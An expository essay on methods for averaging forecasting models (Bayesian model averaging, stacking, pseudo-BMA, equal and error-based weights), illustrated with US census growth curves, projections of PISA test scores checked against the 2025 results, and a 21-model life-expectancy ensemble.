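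Stacking also handles overlapping candidates better than BMA. Yao and colleagues kept the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. BMA shifted weight to the copies and its forecasts got worse, while the stacked forecast did not change. Stacking therefore requires no adjustment to the prior probabilities of near-duplicate growth curves.

### Exponentiated scores and past errors

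A simpler scheme, *pseudo-BMA*, replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of a model's held-out densities:

wₖ ∝ exp(Σᵢ ln pᵢₖ)

In the five-year example, pseudo-BMA gives the line a weight of 0.85, close to the stacking weight of 0.8. If the pattern of four good years and one bad continues, the line's pseudo-BMA weight rises to 0.97 after ten forecasts and 0.999 after twenty, while its stacking weight doesn't change. Pseudo-BMA scores each model separately, so it converges on a single model, as BMA does.

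Yao and colleagues also propose *pseudo-BMA+*, which repeatedly assigns random importance to the held-out observations, recomputes the model weights each time and averages them. This keeps the weights further from 0 and 1. In their M-open simulations, pseudo-BMA+ forecast better than plain pseudo-BMA but worse than stacking.

Other schemes use only the size of past errors, as some projections of life expectancy do. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) lists weights proportional to 1/L, 1/L² and exp(1/L), where L is a model's average loss. For average errors of 2 and 3 points, the better model receives weights of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.54, respectively. The exponential weight depends on the units. If the same errors are 0.2 and 0.3 on another scale, it rises from 0.54 to 0.84. The other two weights do not depend on the units, but they shift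 away from a poor model only slowly. When L measures the error of the central forecast, the weights also do not reflect whether each model's interval had the right width.

### Why the held-out data should come last

Yao and colleagues use *leave-one-out validation*, which holds out each observation in turn and fits the model to all the others. This test is too easy for trend projections, because a model can predict year 5 of a ten-year series using data from years 4 and 6, whereas a projection can use only data from earlier years.

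The table compares a straight line with a quadratic when the true trend is a straight line with independent errors. Each entry is the standard deviation of the forecast error divided by the standard deviation of the errors around the trend.

| Task | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in year 5 from the other nine years | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Forecast year 11 from ten years | 1.21 | 1.54 |
| Forecast year 15 from ten years | 1.48 | 3.86 |

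The quadratic's unnecessary parameter raises its error by 8 percent in the middle of the series, 27 percent one year ahead and 161 percent five years ahead. Leave-one-out scores come mostly from interior points, so they barely penalise the flexibility that increases projection error. They also understate the effect of accumulating shocks, because in a random walk a missing value between two known neighbours has half the variance of a forecast one year ahead.

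*Leave-future-out validation* uses only earlier data for each forecast. As Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) describe it in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, the analyst fits the models to the first L observations (the minimum needed to fit them), scores the forecast of the next M, adds one observation and repeats. They compared this method with leave-one-out on 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron, with L = 20 and M = 1. The summed log score was −93.5 for leave-future-out and −88.9 for leave-one-out. In their simulations, leave-one-out was too optimistic for every model except a constant one, especially for models with a trend. They always fitted the model that had generated the simulated data, so the results don't show how often this optimism changes which curve ranks first.

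The method produces N − M − L + 1 forecasts from N observations. With ten observations and L = 5, that is five forecasts one year ahead, three at three years ahead, or one at five years ahead. The three three-year forecasts cover overlapping years and share many of the same shocks. Bürkner and colleagues suggest using every Mth forecast to estimate uncertainty, which would leave one of these three. Raising L makes the early fits more reliable but leaves fewer forecasts.

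Leave-one-out keeps all ten scores, but they are also unreliable. Yao and colleagues found that such scores were poor estimates of forecasting accuracy when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. A straight line has three parameters, including the size of its errors, so it would need at least fifteen observations.

Data on several countries or age groups can help estimate the weights. Barigou, Goffard and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation*, held out the most recent years of national death rates, which cover every age in every year. Stacking and pseudo-BMA both forecast better than BMA on simulated and real data. Kaplan, Harra and colleagues (2025), in *Stacking Models of Growth*, stacked three curves fitted to many countries' test scores. But the same shock can affect many ages and countries at once,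 so a hundred death rates from one pandemic year are much less informative than one death rate from each of a hundred years.

### The census example again

Leave-future-out validation is possible for the three census models if the forecasts begin in 1860, when there were seven growth rates. An analyst refits each equation every ten years and forecasts growth over the next decade. The calculation uses flat priors on the coefficients and on the log of the error standard deviation. These improper priors are harmless because the first seven growth rates already give a proper posterior. The table shows each model's predictive density at the growth rate that occurred. A density can exceed one because growth varies over a range much narrower than one unit.

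| Decade | Exponential | Logistic type | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860s | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| 1870s | 8.6 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| 1880s | 3.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| 1890s | 1.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 1900s | 2.0 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

The next table shows the 1910 projections, in millions, averaged using the weights each scheme produces from these forecasts. The census counted 151 million people in 1950 and 331 million in 2020.

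| Scheme | Exponential | Logistic type | Gompertz | Mean for 1950 | Mean for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMA, from BIC | 0.0004 | 0.914 | 0.086 | 151 | 214 |
| Stacking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 147 | 179 |
| Pseudo-BMA | 0.0006 | 0.750 | 0.249 | 160 | 280 |
| Inverse mean squared error | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 189 | 614 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 203 | 808 |

Stacking gives all the weight to the logistic-type model, because the Gompertz model forecasts better in only one decade and by too small a margin to receive any weight. The forecast then has a ceiling of 182 million and loses the upper tail that had included the 2020 count. Stacking does not assume that one of the models is true, but it was still overconfident here because five forecasts were too few to show that the Gompertz model would be useful later.

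The error weights are also flawed, because they mostly reflect a shock that no model predicted. All three models missed the 1860s, the decade of the Civil War, by about the same amount. That decade accounts for 83 percent of the logistic-type model's squared error and 72 percent of the Gompertz model's. The exponential model keeps 18 percent of the weight and contributes half of the projected mean for 2020.

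These weights also come from forecasts one decade ahead, while 2020 was eleven decades ahead. Testing the forty-year horizon to 1950 would leave only two forecasts, and the series is too short to test a 110-year horizon.

### The case for equal weights

Equal weights require no estimation. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts matches or beats a combination with estimated weights, a result they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces the term to Stock and Watson in 2004. The main explanation is that estimated weights contain error, which can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights improve it.

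The five-year stacking example shows the trade-off. Suppose the line fails in one year out of five on average, independently each year, so that its best weight is 0.8. Weights estimated from five forecasts score on average 0.057 per forecast below the best mixture, and equal weights score 0.064 below it. Estimating the weights from five forecasts is therefore only slightly better than using equal weights, even though the best weights are far from equal. In large samples, the expected loss in score from estimating the weights is about 1/(2n) per forecast for each free weight, where n is the number of independent held-out forecasts. Three candidates have two free weights, because the weights sum to one.

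The possible gain is also often small. Geweke and Amisano used three standard models to forecast seven American economic series one quarter ahead from 1966 to 2010.

| Forecast | Average log score per quarter |
|---|---|
| Best single model | −6.107 |
| Equal weights | −5.803 |
| Best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight | −5.801 |

From the early 1970s, BMA gave essentially all its weight to one model. Mixing the models improved the score by 0.3 a quarter, but the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight, would have added only 0.002 to the equal-weight score. By the large-sample formula, estimating two free weights lowers the score by about 0.006 a quarter after 179 quarters, three times that gain. According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), Elliott and Liao showed theoretically that under realistic restrictions on how forecast errors vary together, the best weights may gain little over a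 simple average even before estimation error.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy can miss large differences caused by the weights when they compare two mixtures of the same models, because uncertainty in the models themselves can hide those differences. This weakens some of the evidence for the puzzle, since a test that finds no significant difference is poor evidence that the weights do not matter.

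Recent studies with more data often favour estimated weights. Bosch and colleagues compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series. Compared with the median forecast, weights based on past performance reduced average error by about 4 percent and fitted linear combinations by about 5 percent. But they kept only series at least eight times as long as the forecast horizon, which for a ten-year projection would mean at least eighty years of annual data. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) also found that fitted weights beat every fixed rule, for measurements of intensive-care patients, and describes the puzzle as a question of how much data is available for each weight.

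The advantage over equal weights varies by application. In *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025), a form of stacking ranked first in 31 of 53 regions and equal weights in only one. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights also did worse than most other methods at forecasting the date of the first hard freeze. By contrast, the neural network in *The Simulacrum* (2026) beat an equal average of two forecasts in only about 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

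Equal weights work best when every candidate is reasonable. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish combining for adaptation, which aims to match the best single forecast, from combining for improvement, which aims to beat all of them. A simple average suits improvement but can perform poorly when one candidate is much better than the rest. In the census example, an equal average of the other two models projects 380 million for 2020, and including the exponential, which the data had clearly rejected by 1910, raises this to 808 million.

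As a compromise, Qian and colleagues include the simple average as an extra candidate. Another option is a prior that pulls the weights towards equality, as several formulas in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) do. For two models, one simple version adds ln w₁ + ln w₂ to the summed log score. This lowers the line's weight in the stacking example from 0.80 to 0.64 with five forecasts, but only to 0.73 with twenty.

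### The reply for BMA

BMA uses every observation. As Bürkner and colleagues point out, the log marginal likelihood is a leave-future-out score with M = 1 and L = 0. In the census example, BMA uses all twelve growth rates, while stacking estimates its weights from five.

BMA can also use knowledge from outside the series, such as Verhulst's reasons for expecting American growth to slow. Stacking can use such knowledge only through its effect on the held-out forecasts, and by the time there are enough of them, the data may have made the prior unnecessary.

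BMA is also less at risk of converging on one model when the series is short. In the example by Yao and colleagues, the model it eventually converges on leads by a factor of only about 2.7 after ten observations, and the census weights in 1860 were still spread over all three models.

The weakness of this reply is BMA's sensitivity to the priors. Yao and colleagues ran an M-closed simulation with fifteen regressions, the largest of which was true. In large samples, almost every method found the true model, but BMA and selection by marginal likelihood did not, which they attribute to the priors on the coefficients. BMA can therefore do badly with poorly chosen priors even when one of the candidates is true. Barigou and colleagues gave their mortality models deliberately vague priors, so their results are weaker evidence against BMA with informative priors.

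BMA is also better suited to questions about the curves themselves. If one candidate levels off and another does not, the posterior probabilities measure the evidence for a ceiling, given the candidates and priors. Stacking weights do not measure that evidence. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) proves that removing one model can reduce another model's positive weight to zero, so a weight of zero is not evidence that a curve is wrong.

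### Choosing a scheme

The number of independent held-out forecasts at the horizon of interest matters more than the length of the series. With three candidates, estimating the weights costs roughly 0.1 per forecast when there are ten forecasts and 0.02 when there are fifty. This suggests a working rule, with approximate thresholds:

| Independent held-out forecasts | Weights for a projection |
|---|---|
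| Fewer than 10 | BMA with informative priors, or equal weights |
| 10 to 50 | Stacking with a pull towards equal weights |
| More than 50 | Stacking with leave-future-out scores |

Most single national series fall in the first row. BMA is the better choice there if the analyst can defend the priors and the weights stay similar under other reasonable priors. If the weights vary widely, equal weights are safer, but only after removing candidates that the data or subject knowledge clearly rule out. For a question such as whether growth is slowing, BMA is the right choice however long the series is, because only its weights measure evidence for one curve over another. When the projection extends further ahead than any available test, good short-range scores do not justify giving one curve all the weight.

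## Projections of national test scores

David Kaplan, an educational psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has applied model averaging to test scores in three studies with colleagues. In each study, the researchers first fit a growth curve to the scores of every state or country to estimate its growth rate. They then predict those rates from indicators such as school staffing, averaging over many possible sets of indicators.

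### American states, 2003 to 2017

The first study, a proof of concept from 2021, used grade 8 mathematics scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test of students in every American state. The study covered eight rounds from 2003 to 2017 in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Its growth curve was a latent basis model that fixed the first three rounds at their calendar positions and estimated the positions of the other five. Boys' scores rose by about 0.93 points a year and girls' by about 0.90.

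Six predictors of these growth rates gave 64 possible regressions. The predictors were changes, over roughly the same years, in enrolment, pupils per teacher, the number of teachers, school revenue, the share of students eligible for subsidised lunches, and reading scores. A predictor's *inclusion probability* is the total posterior probability of the models that contain it. The inclusion probability of the change in reading scores was 1.00 for boys and almost as high for girls, and that of the change in enrolment was 0.72 for girls. The most probable single regression had a posterior probability of 0.40 for boys and only 0.17 for girls, so choosing it alone would have ignored most of the plausible models.

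The researchers repeated the analysis with ten parameter priors and several model priors. For each model prior, the parameter priors gave almost identical predictive scores. A binomial model prior with an expected size of four predictors scored slightly better than the others. The agreement among parameter priors is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the four priors with a fixed g used similar values (36, 50, 50 and 60). The curvature and census examples showed that weights can change greatly when the prior width changes a hundredfold, but they should change little over this range.

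The study predicted growth rates only for years that had already been observed and did not forecast later scores. Its strongest predictor of growth in mathematics, the change in reading, would be difficult to use in a forecast because an analyst would first have to project reading. The researchers suggest using such a model for scenarios instead, for example to estimate how much growth in mathematics to expect if reading improves by a given amount.

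### Stacked forecasts of mathematics scores

The second study, *Stacking Models of Growth*, examined countries instead of states, using mathematics scores from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Kaplan and colleagues fitted three curves to average scores in the five rounds from 2009 to 2022: a straight line, a latent basis model that freed the position of 2022, and another that also freed at least one earlier round. The straight line had the best leave-one-out score, but they considered the margin unimportant and chose the curve that freed only 2022, to allow for an effect of the pandemic.

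The researchers stacked eight regressions rather than the three curves. Each regression predicts countries' growth rates from a different group of indicators, such as poverty and women's employment, or students' resources at home. The researchers had planned to use changes in these indicators, as in the American study, but too many values were missing, so they used levels from around 2009. Levels are also more useful for forecasting because an analyst would know them in advance.

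The table shows the weights and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and estimated growth rates. A lower divergence is better. The analysis covers 53 countries and economies.

| Indicators | Weight, boys | Weight, girls | Divergence, boys | Divergence, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural population, teaching hours, staff pay | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.331 | 0.300 |
| Income, poverty, women's employment | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.368 | 0.327 |
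| Home resources, parents' occupations | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.363 | 0.303 |
| Enrolment, school entry ages | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.390 | 0.333 |
| Four other groups | 0 | 0 | 0.356 to 0.446 | 0.340 to 0.415 |
| Stacked mixture | | | 0.316 | 0.279 |

The stacked mixture beat the best single model by about 5 percent for boys and 7 percent for girls. For girls, the model with the lowest divergence received a weight of 0.06, because stacking weights models by how much they improve the combined prediction. Pseudo-BMA, which scores each model separately, gave that model half of the total weight and produced a slightly better mixture, with a divergence of 0.274.

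These gains concern growth rates estimated from the same five rounds, not future scores. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure uses the leave-one-out densities twice, which could make the results too optimistic. They recommend a stricter test, withholding the latest round and forecasting it, but don't report one. Their mixture also gave too little probability to the steepest declines in the data.

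Another weakness is the estimated starting point, an average score of 470.0 in 2009 with a 90 percent interval from 469.8 to 470.2. Scores from 54 countries that range over more than a hundred points cannot determine an average that precisely, so the interval probably reflects a very narrow prior. Any error in that prior would pass directly into the forecast.

For 2025, all eight models and the mixture forecast a continued slow decline in mathematics. Kaplan and colleagues put the average decline at about two points every three years. In their graph, the individual models' forecasts cluster around the mixture's, so the choice of weights hardly affects the central forecast.

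### Projections to 2033 for 53 countries

The third study, from November 2025, projects the share of students who reach minimum proficiency, which PISA defines as Level 2, with a cutoff of 407 points in reading and 420 in mathematics. Kaplan and colleagues used the same five rounds and 53 countries, and modelled the logit of the share. They analysed boys and girls separately in each subject.

The paper again compares a straight line with two latent basis models. It describes the second latent basis model inconsistently, once as freeing every round from 2015 onward and elsewhere as freeing only 2018 and 2022. The table gives each model's leave-one-out score, which is minus twice the summed log score, so lower is better. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the pseudo-BMA weight that these scores imply for the curve the paper chose.

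| Group | Straight line | 2022 free (chosen) | Earlier rounds also free | Implied weight of chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, boys | 215.6 | 215.7 | 215.8 | 0.33 |
| Reading, girls | 259.5 | 258.6 | 259.4 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics, boys | 207.3 | 207.1 | 204.0 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics, girls | 237.6 | 237.4 | 239.3 | 0.43 |

Kaplan and colleagues saw virtually no difference among the curves and chose the one that frees 2022, again to allow for the pandemic. Its implied weight is below one half in every group and only 15 percent for boys' mathematics. The differences in score are small and uncertain, so these weights should not be taken literally, but they provide no basis for giving one curve all the weight. The choice of curve also changes the sign of the estimated rate of progress in girls' mathematics, which is slightly positive under the chosen curve and slightly negative under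 the other two, although all three intervals include zero.

The averaging began after this choice. The paper lists 31 predictors of the growth rate, two of which were removed because they duplicated others. The remaining 29 can be combined into about 540 million possible regressions. The most probable regression had a posterior probability of 0.03 or 0.04 in each group, which is strong evidence against relying on a single set of predictors.

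The probabilities of all the models explored added up to between 0.47 and 0.56. Since the probabilities of all possible models add up to one, the remaining half or so belongs to models not included in that total. Kaplan and colleagues interpret a total well below one as a sign of model uncertainty, but the low probability of the best model is better evidence of it.

Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same prior probability, so each predictor started with an inclusion probability of 0.5. Only eight of the 116 combinations of predictor and group ended above that level. The highest were 0.96 for girls' mathematics and 0.90 for boys' mathematics, both for the change in the number of primary-age children out of school. For reading, the highest were 0.78 for boys, for the change in the share of pre-primary teachers who are women, and 0.56 for girls, for the change in women's share of employment.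 The researchers conclude that even the important predictors had a modest effect on growth, and that the field needs better theory about what changes national scores.

The averaged growth rates imply that about 65 percent of students will be at or above minimum proficiency through 2033, in both subjects and for both sexes. About 35 percent would remain below it, so the countries would miss the United Nations goal for 2030. The paper also gives projections for four countries, and each entry shows the percentage at minimum proficiency in 2009 and the projection for 2033.

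| Country | Reading, boys | Reading, girls | Mathematics, boys | Mathematics, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 68 → 59 | 88 → 66 | 69 → 62 | 65 → 64 |
| Germany | 76 → 70 | 87 → 67 | 83 → 71 | 80 → 73 |
| United Kingdom | 77 → 76 | 86 → 80 | 82 → 75 | 77 → 82 |
| United States | 79 → 66 | 86 → 68 | 80 → 59 | 73 → 67 |

Some of these projections look doubtful even without new data to test them. German girls led boys in reading by 11 percentage points in 2009 but are projected to trail them by 3 in 2033. American boys led girls in mathematics by 7 points but are projected to trail them by 8. Such reversals are possible, but they may also come from the method. The model uses separate growth rates and separate averages over predictors for boys and girls, and it does not keep the gap between them within a plausible range.

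Kaplan and colleagues compared each country's averaged growth rate with the rate estimated directly from its scores. They report that the two rates agreed within the 95 percent range in every group for Croatia and Germany. The fit was good for German mathematics but weaker for German reading and for three of the four Croatian groups.

### What the averaging leaves out

The third study averages over sets of predictors, which is useful because no set is clearly best. But it gives all the weight to one growth curve, so the between-model variance in its projection comes only from the choice of predictors.

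In the stacking study, Kaplan and colleagues recommend averaging over curves when the curves give very different growth rates, and call the result a "super-ensemble". They found no important differences, so they considered averaging unnecessary. That is a reasonable argument for describing growth between 2009 and 2022, but a weaker one for a projection to 2033, because curves that agree over the observed years can diverge later. Their leave-one-out test cannot detect this, because it predicts each country's growth from the other countries over the same years and never tests a curve's predictions for a later round.

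The latent basis model also needs a rule for placing later rounds on the curve, and the third study does not state which one it used. An invented country shows how much this can matter. Suppose 75 percent of its students reach minimum proficiency in 2009, and the logit of that share falls by 0.02 a year. On this scale 2022 would normally have position 13, but a sharp drop moves it to 19, as if six extra years of decline had occurred. The share in 2022 is then 67.2 percent. Three simple rules for the following years give these projections:

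| Rule after 2022 | 2025 | 2029 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores return to the old line | 68.5 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| The drop is permanent, and the old pace resumes | 65.9 | 64.1 | 62.2 |
| The pace of 2018 to 2022 continues | 63.8 | 59.1 | 54.2 |

All three rules fit the five observed rounds equally well, because they differ only after 2022. By 2033 their projections span 11 percentage points. If the analyst weights the rules equally, this spread contributes a standard deviation of 4.6 points to the forecast. Averaging over predictors would not include this uncertainty.

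In the third study, each predictor is a change between 2009 and 2022 (or 2021), such as a fall in the number of children out of school. Carrying the resulting growth rate forward to 2033 also requires assuming that these changes will keep having the same effect, or that similar changes will continue. A country that has already enrolled nearly all its children cannot repeat that improvement.

The two-stage design can also hide uncertainty. In the American study, the researchers estimated each state's growth rate and then entered it into the averaging software as if it were observed data, although a rate estimated from a few noisy rounds is uncertain. A single model that estimated growth rates and the effects of predictors together would carry that uncertainty through to the forecast.

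Kaplan and colleagues give practical reasons for several other choices:

- They used BMA, although they find it hard to justify the assumption that the true model is among the candidates, because an earlier comparison on PISA data found that it predicted slightly better than stacking.
- They used the unit information prior and equal model probabilities because, as noted earlier, the other priors they tried gave virtually the same predictive performance. The fixed values of g ran from 53 to more than 800, a much wider range than in the American study.
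- They filled in missing indicators only once, because repeated imputation caused problems with convergence. They acknowledge that several imputations would be better. For one enrolment measure, only eight of the 53 countries had reported a figure for 2022, so they used the 2021 figures where possible.

### The PISA results for 2025

The OECD published the PISA 2025 results on 8 September 2026. According to its *Student performance in PISA 2025*, average scores across 35 member countries fell by 9 points in mathematics and 14 in reading between 2022 and 2025. The OECD estimates that students gain about 20 points in a year of schooling at the age PISA tests, so the reading decline equals about two thirds of a year. According to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), the mathematics decline followed a 15-point drop between 2018 and 2022, the largest ever recorded.

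Comparing the projections with the OECD average is misleading because the two cover different countries. The stacking study's straight-line estimates, a starting score of 470 and a loss of 0.5 points a year, put the average mathematics score of its 54 countries and economies at 462 in 2025. The OECD average that year was 463, but the match is a coincidence. In 2018, the same line gave about 465, while the OECD average was about 487.

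Changes in scores allow a better comparison. Of the 53 countries in the stacked forecast, 36 belong to the OECD. If those members lost about 9 points on average, the other 17 would have had to gain about 13 for the whole group to lose only 2. That is unlikely, because the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics scores outside the organisation fell by 8 points between 2015 and 2025, although that figure includes countries outside the forecast. Mathematics scores therefore almost certainly fell faster than in the stacked forecast.

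Different weights could not have prevented this error, since all eight models forecast a similar slow decline. A different assumption about the curve might have helped. If the OECD average in mathematics had continued to fall at its 2018–2022 pace, it would have lost about 11 points by 2025, close to the actual 9. It had been roughly flat before 2018, so a return to that earlier pace would have meant almost no further loss. In reading, the average fell by almost 10 points between 2018 and 2022, and continuing at that pace would have meant a loss of about 7 points by 2025, half the actual decline.

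This comparison uses hindsight and covers only OECD members, but it is evidence against treating 2022 as a temporary interruption. It also shows why a curve in which the faster decline continues belonged among the candidate models.

### Minimum proficiency in 2025

The third study projects the share of students who are proficient, so its projections cannot be tested directly against average scores. The OECD reports in its country note for the United States that, on average across its members, 65 percent of students reached Level 2 or above in mathematics and 69 percent did so in reading. The mathematics figure equals the study's projection for the 53 countries, but again the two groups of countries differ.

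All 17 non-members in the study took part in 2025. Their average science score was 443, compared with 482 for the OECD, and only Singapore, Macao and Hong Kong scored above the OECD average. Science scores are an imperfect guide to mathematics, but these countries probably also have a lower share of students at minimum proficiency in mathematics than the OECD. If so, the average share for all 53 was already below 65 percent in 2025, eight years before the end of the projection. For reading, the average would be 65 percent if about 57 percent of students in the 17 non-members reached Level 2, so the OECD figure alone is not enough to tell whether the average was above or below 65 percent.

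The country and measure match more closely for the United States, where 65 percent of students reached minimum proficiency in mathematics and 74 percent in reading in 2025. The paper projects to 2033, but if the logit of each share changes steadily from 2009 and boys and girls are weighted equally, the projections imply 68 percent in mathematics and 73 percent in reading for 2025, both close to the actual results.

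However, the American figures are a weak test. Too few schools and students took part to meet PISA's standards, and the OECD could not rule out bias. In the OECD's most extreme scenarios, missing schools and missing students could each shift the average by about 15 percent of a standard deviation. Either shift would change the mathematics share by roughly 6 percentage points, twice the difference between the projection and the result. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that only Albania, also among the 53 countries, had similar uncertainty.

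Evidence from the United Kingdom is mixed. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports no change in reading performance between 2022 and 2025, which is consistent with the small declines in the projection. The projection for mathematics looks worse. Girls are projected to overtake boys by 2033, and a steady change in the logits would put the share of girls reaching minimum proficiency about 3 percentage points above that of boys by 2025. In England, which has most of the United Kingdom's students, boys averaged 504 points and girls 478, and Schools Week reported no significant change in the gap since 2022. Average scores for England do not exactly measure the United Kingdom's gap in proficiency, but a 26-point lead for boys makes it unlikely that more girls than boys reached the minimum.

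### How much one round can establish

A full test would use the 2025 proficiency shares for boys and girls in each of the 53 countries and weight every country equally, as the growth model does. It would also need the full predictive distribution for 2025. The third study shows prediction intervals only in a graph, so a reader can compare the central projections with the results but cannot calculate a log score or check coverage accurately.

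Even a full test would provide much less information than 53 independent forecasts, because scores fell in many countries at once and the declines probably share some causes. Missing a common shock is therefore closer to one failure than to 53. Likewise, if scores had followed the old trend, accurate forecasts for 53 countries would have been little evidence that the model could predict the next shock.

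One round of test scores can show that the forecast for that round was too high, as it very probably was for mathematics, but not whether the faster decline will last until 2033 or whether averaging over predictors works better than choosing one set. Comparing averaging with choosing one set requires models that make clearly different forecasts, which the eight stacked models did not.

The next PISA round will help with the first question. K-12 Dive reports that PISA has moved to a four-year cycle, so that round is due in 2029. In the invented example, the three rules for extending the curve are 5 percentage points apart in 2025 and 8 points apart in 2029. An analyst making a new projection now has six rounds instead of five, and would have good reason to include both a recovery and a continuing decline among the candidates.

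## Projections of life expectancy and population

Death registers and population counts go back much further than international test scores, so projections from them are easier to test. In *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries*, Kontis, Bennett and colleagues (2017) combined 21 models to project life expectancy to 2030. They call their method BMA, but they weight the models based on past errors. In *What Do Bayesian Methods Offer Population Forecasters?*, Abel, Bijak and colleagues (2010) instead computed posterior probabilities for 18 models of the population of England and Wales.

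### Twenty-one models of mortality

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates at every age stayed at their current levels. Kontis and colleagues therefore projected death rates by age and converted them into life expectancy. Their models differ in how they treat age, birth cohort and time, how much they smooth the rates, and how little weight they give older data. The projections covered 35 countries, each with at least a million people and death records from 1985 through at least 2010.

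For each country and sex, the procedure had four steps:

1. Hold back the last 13 years of data, fit every model to the earlier years and project the missing ones. Thirteen years was the longest period that left enough data in countries whose records begin in 1985.
2. Compute each model's bias, which is the observed life expectancy minus the projected one, averaged over the 13 years.
3. Give each model a weight proportional to exp(−|bias|), with the bias in years.
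4. Refit every model to all the data, draw simulated death rates from each in proportion to its weight, and pool the draws.

Kontis and colleagues tested the combined forecast on 24 countries with records from 1960.

| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute bias over 22 years, combined forecast | 0.68 years | 1.09 years |
| Mean absolute bias over 22 years, best single model | 1.00 years | 1.39 years |
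| Coverage of 90 percent intervals | 90.2% | 83.9% |
| Between-model share of the variance in the final projections | 36% | 41% |

Combining the models reduced the error by about a third for women and a fifth for men, and the advantage over the best single model grew with the length of the test. Leaving out groups of models increased the error. The men's intervals were somewhat too narrow, since 16 percent of outcomes fell outside them instead of the expected 10 percent.

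Leaving out the between-model variance would make the standard deviation of the final projections about 20 percent smaller for women and 23 percent smaller for men. The women's intervals had almost exactly the right coverage, so narrowing them by a fifth would probably have made their coverage too low.

### Weights that depend on the unit

The formula in this study converts forecast errors into weights. It contains no marginal likelihood or prior model probability, so the weights are not posterior model probabilities, and a weight of 0.1 does not mean that a model has a 10 percent chance of being true. As with the exp(1/L) scheme, the weights depend on the unit of measurement.

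If two models have biases of 0.5 years and 1 year, the ratio of their weights is exp(0.5), or 1.6. In months, the same biases are 6 and 12, and the ratio is exp(6), or about 400. The next table extends the example to 21 invented models with biases from 0 to 2 years in steps of 0.1. The effective number of models is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals 21 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single model has all the weight.

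| Unit of bias | Weight ratio, biases of 0.5 and 1 year | Largest of the 21 weights | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades | 1.05 | 0.05 | 20.9 |
| Years | 1.6 | 0.11 | 15.6 |
| Months | 403 | 0.70 | 1.9 |

Changing the unit of the bias should make no difference, but it turns a broad average into something close to the choice of one model. Writing the weight as exp(−|bias|/s), where s is a scale in the same unit as the bias, fixes this. Measuring the bias in years without a scale is the same as setting s to one year.

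If a model's bias followed a double-exponential distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, exp(−|bias|/s) would be proportional to the likelihood of that bias, and s would be the average absolute bias. So s should be about as large as the bias of a reasonable model over the test period. In the 22-year test, the average biases ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 years, so one year was a reasonable choice for life expectancy.

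The same formula can fail badly for other outcomes. If two models miss a population by 100,000 and 200,000 people, and the analyst works in thousands, the ratio of their weights is exp(100), so the second model gets almost no weight. If two models miss a literacy rate, written as a share, by 0.01 and 0.10, the ratio is only 1.09, although one error is ten times the other.

The bias measure also has weaknesses that no choice of scale can fix. Positive and negative errors cancel, so a model that starts a year too low and ends a year too high can have a bias of zero and receive the largest weight, even though it is moving steadily away from the observed values. Like other measures of central error, bias ignores the width of each model's interval.

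### Why nearly flat weights may have worked

When all the biases are below one year, no model can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. If the models in the study had biases of about that size, their combination was close to a simple average. That may have been an advantage for several reasons.

A model's errors over the 13 withheld years in one country are correlated, because a model that underestimates the fall in deaths from heart disease in one year will usually underestimate it in the next. The 13 errors therefore contain little more information than one or two independent errors. Weights that responded strongly to them would partly reflect luck, as the stacking weights did in the census example.

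Equal weights also let errors cancel. If one model projects a life expectancy one year too high and another projects 0.6 years too low, their average is only 0.2 years too high. Giving all the weight to the second model, which had the smaller error, would leave an error of 0.6 years, three times as large.

The weights also do not concentrate on one model as the record gets longer, because the formula uses the average error. A model with the same bias over 26 years as over 13 gets the same weight, whereas BMA would shift the weight towards one model.

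Like equal weights, nearly flat weights are safe only if all the candidate models are reasonable. Here, a model with a bias of two years would still have had 14 percent as much weight as an unbiased one. But the 21 candidates were all specialised models of death rates, and none was as implausible as the exponential in the census example. The published comparison with the best single model is good evidence for combining the models, but it doesn't show that this formula works better than equal weights.

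### The life expectancy projections so far

Kontis and colleagues projected that life expectancy would rise between 2010 and 2030 in every country, with a probability of at least 65 percent for women and 85 percent for men. The rise was least certain for Japanese women. The projection that attracted the most attention was a 57 percent probability that life expectancy for South Korean women would exceed 90 years, which some researchers had considered practically unattainable.

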